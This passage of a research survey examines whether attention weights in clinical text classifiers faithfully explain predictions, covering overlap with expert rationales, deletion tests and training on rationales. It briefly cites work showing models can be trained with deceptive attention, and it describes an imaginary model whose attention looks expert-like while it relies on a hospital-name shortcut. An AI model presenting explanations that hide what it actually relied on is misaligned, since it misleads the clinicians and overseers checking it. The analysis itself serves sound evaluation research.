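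The small difference may also be due to training. Of the 248 documents, 181 came from MDACE, so the model was trained on examples of the words these coders tend to mark. A model not trained on such examples might use different wording from the coders more often and gain more from matching by meaning.

A language model used to compare meanings can make mistakes, and its results depend on how lenient its instructions are. Attention highlights would also be harder for it to assess than the written evidence in this study. Beckh and colleagues mention a highlight consisting of "pirin", from "aspirin". In an example from *MDACE*, the coder marked "Acute Renal Failure" and the model's attention highlighted "Renal" twice and "creatinine" once. Doctors measure creatinine to detect kidney failure, so the highlight is relevant, but it doesn't mean the same as the coder's words.

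### What the 2025 coding study measured

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* compared several sources of evidence with the medically trained annotators' marks in 64 of the 150 discharge summaries. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the evidence | Tokens in the same place | Same tokens anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Passages chosen by Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1% | 37.3% |
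| Passages chosen by LLaMA 3.3 | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Medical terms linked to the code | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Attention in PLM-ICD | 4.3% | 8.8% |

The researchers concluded that attention does not align with human explanations. But they highlighted the 200 tokens with the highest attention for each code, while the annotators marked only about 13. In total, the researchers highlighted 173,633 tokens and the annotators marked 12,517. Even if the highlights had included every marked token, F1 would have been only 13%, less than half of Gemini's score.

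Recall gives a more useful comparison here than F1, which makes attention look worse than it was. Attention found 32% of the marked tokens. Gemini clearly did better, finding 51% with less than a sixth as many highlights. Its F1 score of 30% should be compared with the 53% that the two human annotators reached with each other, not with 100%.

The same study shows how much an overlap score can depend on annotators' habits. For the most common hypertension code, the researchers gave Gemini examples of the annotators' marks from five records and then tested it on the others. F1 for tokens in the same place doubled from 27% to 54%, although the number of marked tokens Gemini found went from 92 to 88, in a slightly smaller test set. The score rose because Gemini had learned from the examples how much text the annotators tended to mark, and highlighted 182 tokens instead of 526.

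### A human benchmark from dermatology

It makes little sense to expect a model to match experts better than experts match each other. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of agreement in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their system distinguishes melanomas from moles in photographs and explains its diagnoses with features from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns". Clinicians diagnosed the same images without help and chose their reasons from the same list.

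Chanda and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which is the same as F1 for two sets. The average overlap was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, over 1,089 images, and 0.28 between two clinicians, over 5,165 pairs. The system therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, even though 0.27 looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1.

Choosing from a list rules out synonyms, abbreviations and differences in where a passage begins, so the low agreement must have other causes. In both comparisons, the median overlap was close to zero, so in about half the cases the two sets of reasons had almost nothing in common. Zero overlap between two clinicians on a single image is therefore quite normal. Overlap also depended on the diagnosis, averaging 0.46 when the system and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole.

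The system used ResNet50, a convolutional image network, rather than an attention-based model. Chanda and colleagues had trained it on dermatologists' explanations, and they used a gradient method called Grad-CAM to show where in the image a feature was. The result therefore can't show how well attention in a text classifier would match experts, but it does show why a study needs a human benchmark.

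WellXplain can't provide a human benchmark because its annotators chose the words jointly. A researcher could create one fairly cheaply by asking a clinician to pick the four most important words in each of 100 posts and scoring the choices with the AO rule. The best model's 0.26 would be about half the human level if the clinician scored 0.50, but close to it if the clinician scored 0.30.

Clinicians' trust in the system depended very little on whether it gave the same reasons as they did. Chanda and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between trust and overlap in reasons among images where the clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis.

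### Marking and rating

Experts can also rate a model's highlights. They can then accept any passage that supports the label, so repeated mentions and synonyms no longer count against the model. But every new model needs new ratings, whereas a set of marks can be reused.

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, asked a physician to rate snippets for 100 codes that their model had predicted. The model, CAML, is a convolutional network with separate attention weights for each code. For each code, the physician saw one snippet from each of four methods, without knowing which method produced which. Each snippet was the four-word phrase that the method scored highest, plus five words on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could also label it "highly informative".

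| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

For the code "systolic heart failure", attention picked out a phrase about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not select. Logistic regression picked out "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative.

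The second method in the table looks for the phrase most similar to the official description of the code. It uses nothing from inside CAML, but the physician accepted its snippets about as often as those from attention. High ratings are therefore evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. Mullenbach and colleagues note that the comparison slightly favored this method because they left out cases where the record shared no words with the description. With only 100 codes, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and one physician made all the judgments.

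Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce these results. They obtained the physician's ratings, but the record of which method had produced each snippet was lost. They rebuilt the methods and assigned each snippet to the method that gave it the highest weight. This worked for most of the 99 codes they could use, with conflicts in six. The number of informative snippets rose from 46 to 54 for attention and from 36 to 46 for the network without attention, while the counts for the other two methods changed by at most two. The original ranking is therefore less certain than it appears in the published table.

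Wood-Doughty and colleagues also wanted to rate a new method, a simple linear model that imitates the predictions of a variant of CAML. They had no physician to judge the new snippets, so they trained a classifier on the old ratings to predict the physician's ratings. It was right 67% of the time when its training data included other snippets for the same code, and 61% of the time when it didn't. Since the physician had found 42% of the original snippets informative, always predicting "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time.

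According to this classifier, 65 of the linear model's 99 snippets were informative, compared with 48 for the attention of the model it imitated. But when Wood-Doughty and colleagues allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped considerably, at 39 to 59 for the linear model and 34 to 52 for attention. In an earlier check on the original snippets, the classifier had also ranked the network without attention first, although that network came last in the published ratings. Only new ratings from a physician could establish whether the linear model's explanations are more plausible.

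## Whether attention shows what the model used

A physician can judge whether a highlighted phrase supports a diagnosis, but not whether the model relied on that phrase. The best-known debate about whether attention shows what a model relied on began in 2019 and concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction.

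One test compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the change in output after deleting each word. It used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, tau between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The averages were between 0.38 and 0.47 for hospital discharge summaries, but only 0.08 and 0.13 for newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey.

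Agreement was much higher in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, with tau at least 0.65 on every classification task. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network had lowered agreement, because it mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each position.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention affects the prediction by shuffling the weights 100 times per text while keeping the rest of the model fixed. It also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". The search moved it to "was", and the score stayed at a strongly negative 0.01. Random shuffling changed the score for that review by a median of 0.006. If either word can have the attention without affecting the result, a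 heatmap that highlights "waste" is weak evidence that the word was responsible for the prediction.

Diabetes was an exception. When a summary supported the diagnosis, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the disease.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth for what a model used either. They also noted that tau counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters, so attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words and disagree on the rest. The second caveat matters for the AO score, which uses only the top four tokens.

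Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion. They found that attention "noisily predicts" how important parts of the input are but does not reliably indicate it.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence on rankings but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A model learns its attention together with its other parts, so weights inserted afterwards, separately for each text, don't come from any complete model that could exist. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. A film review in this dataset has 179 tokens on average, and a classifier reduces them to a single number, which more than one set of weights could probably produce.

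"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four stricter tests. The simplest gives every token the same attention weight and checks whether the model performs worse. F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes dataset and from 0.94 to 0.90 on the anemia dataset. It fell by less than 0.01 on the two news datasets, so the paper dropped them. If a model doesn't need its attention layer, altering the attention weights can't reveal much about attention in general.

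In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. For summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, attention differed a lot from seed to seed, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found less remarkable. On single sentences from film reviews, attention was surprisingly stable.

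For the third test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, and trained it to make the same predictions. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. They compared four sets of weights: equal weights, weights the simple network learned for itself, weights from the original recurrent model, and weights from a model trained to have different attention from the original. The table shows F1 scores.

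| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention helped on all four tasks, so it isn't arbitrary. But the test measures whether the weights pick out words useful for the task. Because a different network makes the predictions, the test can't establish that the recurrent model relied on those words.

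The "model trained to differ" is the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, with the loss

loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

A larger λ gives more weight to making the attention different. This method answers their own objection because the new weights come from a complete model that has to work on every text. For all four tasks, they found models that classified about as accurately as the originals, although the attention differed by more than 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Making the attention more different usually made the predictions less similar, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how freely attention can change without changing the predictions.

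The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may be a plausible explanation, but that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of how a model connects the text to its output.

### Why shuffling often changes so little

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that attention weights may not show what a model used if the vectors at all positions are nearly the same, because changing the weights then hardly affects the result. Suppose two positions hold the vectors (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0). Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give (0.98, 0.92), and swapping them changes the result only slightly, to (0.92, 0.98). If the vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap would change the result from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8).

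They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean vector, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. In recurrent networks trained on their datasets, conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77. For discharge summaries, vectors pointing in random directions would have had a conicity of 0.02.

Mohankumar and colleagues then added a penalty for similar vectors during training. On the diabetes task, conicity fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 92.0%. Across their tasks, attention in the new models agreed better with gradients, and shuffling it changed the predictions more. People preferred the new models' highlights in 72% of the business reviews they judged. So changing how a model is trained can make its attention more informative, even without expert rationales.

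This reason may also apply to transformers, which mix information between positions in every layer. But the 2019 shuffling experiments changed the weights in a single layer, and a transformer has many attention heads, so the results don't carry over directly.

### Attention over clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the experiments on medical predictions in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. (Ramin Mohammadi is not the Seyedali Mohammadi who led WellDunn.) They used intensive care notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 common conditions a patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

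In the recurrent models, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. In most cases, very different attention weights gave the same predictions.

They also trained a logistic regression, which gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed coefficient, and replaced the original model's attention with weights based on the sizes of those coefficients. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

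| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Replaced after training | Replaced before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention clearly improved these models, so one can't dismiss the results by saying the tasks don't need it. Yet weights that ignore a word's context worked nearly as well, even in models that had learned to use their own weights, and they were often quite different from the learned ones. Performance fell most on the 25 conditions, where a single coefficient per word may be too crude. A clinician shown heatmaps of both sets of weights could get two different accounts of the same risk score.

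Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to these replacements if the researchers inserted them after training, but not if the model trained with them from the start.

### Deletion tests

A more direct way to find out whether a model relied on certain words is to remove them, as ERASER's two measures of faithfulness do. Their formulas are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

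Here x is the text, r is the set of highlighted tokens, and p is the model's probability for the label it predicted from the full text.

Suppose a model gives the post about the rent a probability of 0.90 for "intellectual and vocational". Without the seven words the expert marked, the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.85. Their comprehensiveness is 0.55 and their sufficiency is 0.05, so the model appears to rely on them. Deleting the four tokens with the highest attention (the start-of-text marker, "My", "and" and the full stop) lowers the probability only to 0.88, and keeping only those four lowers it to 0.30. Their comprehensiveness is 0.02 and their sufficiency is 0.60. In this case attention has missed the words that mattered to the model as well as those that mattered to the expert. (A fair comparison would delete equal numbers of tokens, since deleting seven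 usually does more damage than deleting four.)

DeYoung and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models, so their 2019 results show whether greater agreement with people comes with greater influence on the prediction. The next table gives overlap with human rationales (AUPRC) and comprehensiveness.

| Dataset | Overlap, attention | Overlap, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random |
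|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Pairs of sentences | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the first three datasets, attention matched the human rationales better than LIME did, but deleting LIME's words had more effect on the prediction. On all but the film reviews, deleting the words with the highest attention had little more effect than deleting random words. This test favors LIME, because LIME chooses words by deleting them and watching the prediction. But gradients, which don't have that advantage, also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven ERASER datasets.

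Attention's overlap with the expert explanations was further above chance on the clinical trial reports than on any other dataset, yet deleting the words with the most attention barely changed the model's prediction (comprehensiveness was −0.002). The model was poor at the task, with an F1 of 0.43, and deleting words had little effect whichever method chose them. Still, a study that measured only overlap would have missed this.

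### Deleted words and unfamiliar text

Without the expert's words, the post about the rent becomes "My boss again and I this month." The model was probably never trained on a sentence like this, so its predicted probability may fall because the text is garbled, not because the removed words were important. Sufficiency has the same problem, since it requires a prediction from a few fragments. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that such tests judge explanations on inputs that were absent from training and are unlikely to occur in use.

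One remedy is to train models on incomplete text as well. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds a second copy of every training text, with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. Models trained this way handle missing words much better. But they are new models, so a hospital can't use this method to find out what its existing classifier relies on.

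Another remedy is soft deletion, which keeps or blanks out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its importance score, instead of removing the top tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this approach. In the soft version of sufficiency, the probability of keeping a token equals its score, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text and may look better for that reason alone.

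Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. For example, if four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, an average of 41% of the text is kept. Taking the square roots of the scores gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which raises the average to 60% and leaves the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan used the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their own method, which combines attention with gradients, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

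### The dispute in newer language models

Researchers still judge explanations of newer models by deleting parts of the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from the inputs of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Deleting a sentence should leave more natural text than deleting single words, but it can't show which words in the sentence mattered.

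Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the 2019 dispute to decoders in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They increased attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) by adding a constant to those tokens' scores before the softmax. If these tokens were useful because of how much attention they received, this should have affected how well the models used earlier text. The change had no measurable effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model seemed to get worse, and OPT-1.3B showed mixed effects that roughly canceled out.

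Dangal and Shakya's other experiments suggest that function tokens matter to some models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing an equal number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances they tested. They concluded that function tokens contribute through the information their vectors hold, not through the amount of attention they receive.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Attention to function tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but it started so low that the average weight in OPT-1.3B only went from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase five tokens back, but not at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they looked for effects. They also used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model and changed every head in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the models had not learned to work with the added attention.

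Some heads may still be informative despite this result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method learns how much weight to give each head, then predicts the effects of deletions well from attention. For newer models, the evidence is against treating a plain average of attention as an explanation, but not against every use of attention.

There is still no agreed test of whether attention shows what a model used. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use substitute measures that rest on different assumptions and may reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that no explanation is perfectly faithful and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task.

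### Two models with misleading overlap scores

Overlap and faithfulness can differ widely, as two imaginary classifiers show. Both correctly label this pathology report as breast cancer: "Eastfield Hospital. Biopsy shows invasive ductal carcinoma of the breast." The expert has marked four words: "invasive", "ductal", "carcinoma" and "breast".

Model A relies on the hospital's name, Eastfield, because most of the Eastfield reports in its training data were about breast cancer. Its developers also trained it to attend to the words experts mark. The model does both by copying the hospital's name, in its early layers, into the vectors at the four marked words. Its last layer attends to exactly those four words and gets the name from their vectors.

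Model B reads the four marked words in its early layers and collects their information at the final full stop. Its last layer gives nearly all its attention to that full stop. Most of the rest goes to the other full stop and the markers at the start and end of the text, so none of the four tokens with the most attention is a marked word.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words among the top four tokens | 4 | 0 |
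| Probability from the full report | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability without the marked words | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Probability with another hospital's name | 0.35 | 0.94 |

The overlap score would favor Model A, which has full overlap, over Model B, which has none, even though only Model B predicts for the right reasons. The probabilities are invented, but tests like those in the last two rows would distinguish the models. Swapping the hospital's name also leaves a report that reads normally.

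Both models are plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained real models to keep their predictions while changing their attention, and DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Pruthi and others showing that it is easy to train a model with deceptive attention. Training attention on rationales need not produce a Model A, however. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, found that it made attention more faithful. Edin and colleagues suspected that their coding model mixed information in much the same way as Model B.

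### WellDunn's reason for using attention

Mohammadi and colleagues described attention as "debatable" as an explanation. They used it because WellXplain has expert explanations to check it against, which the datasets in the earlier dispute lacked.

Comparing attention with the words an expert marked doesn't resolve Jain and Wallace's doubts about whether attention shows what the model used. The expert's words are the same for Models A and B, and the comparison leads to the wrong conclusion about both. More marked reports or better experts wouldn't help, because the comparison only tests whether attention agrees with people.

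Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using human labels to test faithfulness, partly because researchers also need to explain wrong predictions. If a model labels the post about the rent as "physical", the words an expert marked for "intellectual and vocational" can't explain why. *QUACKIE* (2020) likewise describes evaluation against human marks as inherently biased toward plausibility.

By 2024, datasets with human rationales also provided evidence. ERASER had combined such rationales with deletion tests in 2019. Attention often highlighted words that matched the human rationales better than other methods' choices did, but the words it highlighted had less influence on the prediction.

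Mohammadi and colleagues went further and wrote that a mismatch between attention and a physician's assessment "implies the model has learned some shortcut", but Model B is a counterexample. A mismatch is a reason to look for a shortcut, but finding one requires testing the model, such as by deleting words or swapping names.

### What a clinician would accept

Mohammadi and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on faithfulness. They expect that physicians won't accept a model whose attention conflicts with their judgment, however accurate it is. If a screening tool flags a post and highlights a full stop, a clinician can't check the result from that highlight and may reasonably ignore the tool. Being told that the full stop's vector contains information about the rent would hardly help. Poor overlap is therefore a defect in software that shows attention to its users, even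 when the model used relevant evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's position is compatible with this argument. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other attention weights could give the same prediction. But they add that people must then judge whether it is plausible, and WellDunn did not ask clinicians whether they would reject the models. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians' trust was almost unrelated to how far the system's reasons overlapped with their own. That system gave its reasons as named features, so highlighted full stops might well bother clinicians more.

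The argument also applies only to tools that display attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when existing methods are designed to measure how important each input is. A developer could keep Model B and display highlights from LIME, which would probably include "carcinoma" because deleting that word changes the prediction.

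Relying on clinicians' acceptance can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Clinicians who judged the two classifiers by their attention would choose Model A, which would start making mistakes as soon as Eastfield sent it reports on other cancers.

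## What changes when models are trained on expert rationales

Model A had a perfect overlap score because its developers had trained it to attend to the words experts mark. Real developers also train models this way, and their experiments help test whether a model with a higher overlap score reasons more like an expert. After training raises the score, researchers can check whether the model has also become more accurate, whether it depends on different words, or whether only its attention has changed.

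Some researchers add the passages that experts marked to the training data as extra texts. Others train the attention weights directly, penalizing attention outside those passages.

### Rationales as extra training texts

Metzner and colleagues collected 99,125 rationales from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Software had already assigned a cancer site to each report with high confidence, and specialists in cancer data reviewed about a tenth of its decisions. When a specialist disagreed with the software, they entered the correct site and highlighted the words that supported it. The rationales therefore come from reports the software got wrong, which the researchers acknowledge may bias their results.

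Preprocessing lost the position of each highlight, so the researchers counted every occurrence of the highlighted words in a report as marked. A model therefore gets credit for attending to any repeat of those words. But if a specialist highlighted only "breast", every "breast" in the report counts, including one in the family history. About 18% of the rationales in the test reports have only one or two words.

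The classifier chooses among 69 cancer sites. It consists of an encoder for long medical texts and two extra attention mechanisms, one for single tokens and one for phrases. Metzner and colleagues trained five versions on different data. They measured overlap on 2,446 marked test reports as the share of high-attention words that lay inside the rationales. This share would be about 4% by chance.

In the next table, macro F1 is the average F1 over all cancer sites, so rare sites count as much as common ones. The last two columns compare the overlap of the five versions.

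| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Overlap, token attention | Overlap, phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.900 | 0.597 | medium | medium |
| Reports without the marked words | 0.900 | 0.579 | medium | medium |
| Rationales alone | 0.780 | 0.426 | lowest | lowest |
| Reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.904 | 0.617 | highest | highest |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.908 | 0.625 | close to highest | medium |

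Adding rationales produced the highest overlap, but adding the same number of ordinary reports, which needed no highlighting, did about as well on token attention. Part of the gain over the first version may therefore come from having twice as many training texts. Only phrase attention improved more with rationales than with extra reports, and Metzner and colleagues describe the overall advantage in overlap as slight.

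The extra reports also gave the best classification. Their lead in accuracy over extra rationales in the table could be due to chance, but the lead is clear in a simpler version of the classifier without the two attention mechanisms, where accuracy was 0.903 with extra reports and 0.888 with extra rationales. The researchers advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to have annotators label new reports instead of marking rationales in old ones.

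The model trained on rationales alone had the lowest overlap with rationales, probably because every word in its training texts was marked, so training never required it to distinguish marked words from unmarked ones. It then had to classify reports about 40 times as long as its training texts.

In all five versions, overlap was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Attending to the expert's words may have helped the model find the right answer, but reports that name the cancer site plainly could also produce this pattern, because they are easier for the model to classify and for the expert to mark.

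Selecting the rationales more carefully made no consistent difference. Metzner and colleagues tried keeping only those that, on their own, led the model to nearly the same prediction as the full report. Dropping the worst 3% of rationales raised macro F1 from 0.617 to 0.620, but dropping the worst 16% lowered it to 0.610. In another experiment, they added only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites. Macro F1 was between 0.583 and 0.590, slightly below the 0.597 for reports alone.

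### Reports without the marked words

The model trained on reports without the words that experts marked had an accuracy of 0.900, the same as the model trained on full reports. Its attention also overlapped the rationales about as much as the other model's did. A model can therefore reach a medium overlap score without training on the passages that experts chose.

A model could learn what it needs from the remaining words in several ways. The rationale is a tiny part of a typical report, so the report may name the organ or the operation elsewhere. A word that one specialist marked can also appear unmarked in thousands of other reports. Some marked words probably remained too, because a report with two rationales seems to have produced two shortened versions, each still containing the other rationale. There were 96,679 shortened reports, one for each rationale, but only 87,252 original ones.

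Macro F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.579, and it also fell in the simpler version of the classifier. Metzner and colleagues infer that the marked words matter more for rare cancers. These cancers have few reports, so the training data contains fewer unmarked occurrences of the same words.

The result shows that the marked words were largely unnecessary in training, but not that the models ignored them at test time. The test reports were complete, so a model could still have relied on "carcinoma of the breast" after learning those words from other reports. Checking this would require a deletion test on a single trained model, removing the marked words from the test reports.

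Metzner and colleagues calculated comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when the marked words are removed, and it was lower than in earlier studies outside medicine. However, they took the probabilities from the experiment that compared training on rationales, full reports and shortened reports. If the probability without the marked words came from the model trained on shortened reports, the score compares two models and can't show how much either one relied on those words.

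### Training attention directly

Extra training texts don't show a model where the important words are in a report. Metzner and colleagues tried giving it that information in preliminary experiments and concluded that extra texts worked better, but their figures are less clear. An attention layer guided by the marks reached a macro F1 of 0.573, compared with 0.562 for the plain classifier with rationales as extra texts. Only the classifier with the two special attention mechanisms did better, and it had already reached 0.582 without rationales. The researchers reported only classification scores for these experiments, so the effect on overlap is unknown.

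Other researchers had already trained attention on human marks before transformers became standard. According to the survey by Mendez Guzman and colleagues, Strout and others found that this training improved both the accuracy and the explanations of a convolutional network. Bao and others trained a model to convert binary human marks into continuous attention scores, which they used to help classifiers that had few labeled examples.

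In medical coding, the *MDACE* researchers added a second term to the loss:

loss = (error in the codes) + λ × (distance between attention and marks)

The number λ sets how much the second term counts. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of shares differs from another. If the target divides all the attention equally among the m tokens marked for a code, the usual form is

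distance = Σ (1/m) × log[(1/m) / a(i)]

where the sum runs over the marked tokens and a(i) is the attention weight of token i. For the report from Eastfield Hospital, m is 4. If each marked word has a weight of 0.01 because nearly all the attention is on a full stop, the distance is log(0.25/0.01), or 3.22. It falls to 0.22 if each marked word has a weight of 0.20, and to zero at 0.25.

The second term depends only on where the attention falls. Model B could reduce it by leaving the information about the cancer at the four marked words instead of collecting it at the full stop, while still basing its prediction on the same words as before. Model A could have a distance of zero and still rely on the hospital's name. Reducing the error in the codes wouldn't correct this either, as long as the name predicts the right code in the training data.

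The target can also penalize attention to valid evidence. If a record mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked one mention, a model that splits its attention equally among all four has a distance of log 4, or 1.39. To reduce this distance, the model has to learn which mention coders tend to mark. This is a concern with the inpatient records in *MDACE*, where the coders marked only sufficient evidence.

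*MDACE* trained a convolutional network on 47,900 discharge summaries, of which only 181 had marked evidence. The table compares the network's attention with and without the second term in the loss. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | Codes only | Codes and marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| Token recall | 33.2 | 46.3 |
| Token F1 | 36.2 | 43.0 |
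| Token F1, same words anywhere | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| Exact-span F1 | 25.3 | 27.8 |

Nearly all of the gain in token F1 came from recall. By these averages, the model trained on marked evidence highlighted about 38% more tokens, and an equally large share of them were correct. The gain was even larger when highlighting the same words anywhere in the record counted as a match, so the model had learned more than which mention coders prefer.

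It still didn't mark evidence the way coders do. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, it exactly matched 30 of the 33 single-token pieces, such as "asthma", but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For "peptic ulcer disease", it highlighted "peptic".

Meanwhile, the model's ability to assign codes barely changed. On a separate set of records, increasing the number of marked training documents from none to 242 raised token F1 for the evidence from 32.0% to 36.8%, while F1 for the codes went from 58.3% to 58.1%. *MDACE* considers the flat code score reasonable because the marked documents were such a small part of the training data.

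### Whether the model relied on different words

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model works in the same way, because it could have switched from a shortcut to proper evidence without any change in accuracy. In a better test, Edin and colleagues trained their coding model with and without the attention term, using ten random seeds for each version, and compared the coders' marks with several attribution methods as well as attention.

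Three of the methods, InputXGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLift, use gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each token while the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real one. DeepLift compares the network's internal values for the real text with those for a reference text. All three assign importance to the original tokens, so their results should depend less on whether the encoder stores information at a diagnosis or at a full stop. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

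| Method | Codes only | Codes and marked evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 | +5.6 |
| InputXGrad | 31.6 | 32.0 | +0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 | +0.3 |
| DeepLift | 31.2 | 31.3 | +0.1 |
| AttInGrad (attention × InputXGrad) | 41.5 | 43.0 | +1.5 |

Only attention's gain was clearly larger than the variation between seeds would explain. It was about 2.7 times the standard error, compared with 1.3 times for AttInGrad and less for the other methods. If the model had learned to rely on the words coders mark, the gradient methods should also have matched those words better. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mainly corrected weaknesses of attention as an explanation and did little to improve the model's underlying logic.

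The small change for AttInGrad is consistent with this, because AttInGrad already corrects some of attention's errors, leaving less for the training to improve.

The gradient methods match the coders' evidence less well than attention does and may be too crude to detect a change in the model's logic, but they did respond to other kinds of training. Edin and colleagues also trained versions of the model without any marked evidence. One version learned to make the same predictions from about 10% of the tokens, and its F1 for InputXGrad rose from 31.6% to 33.1%. A penalty on large gradients had almost the same effect. These gains are small, but they are larger than both the variation between seeds and the gain from marked evidence.

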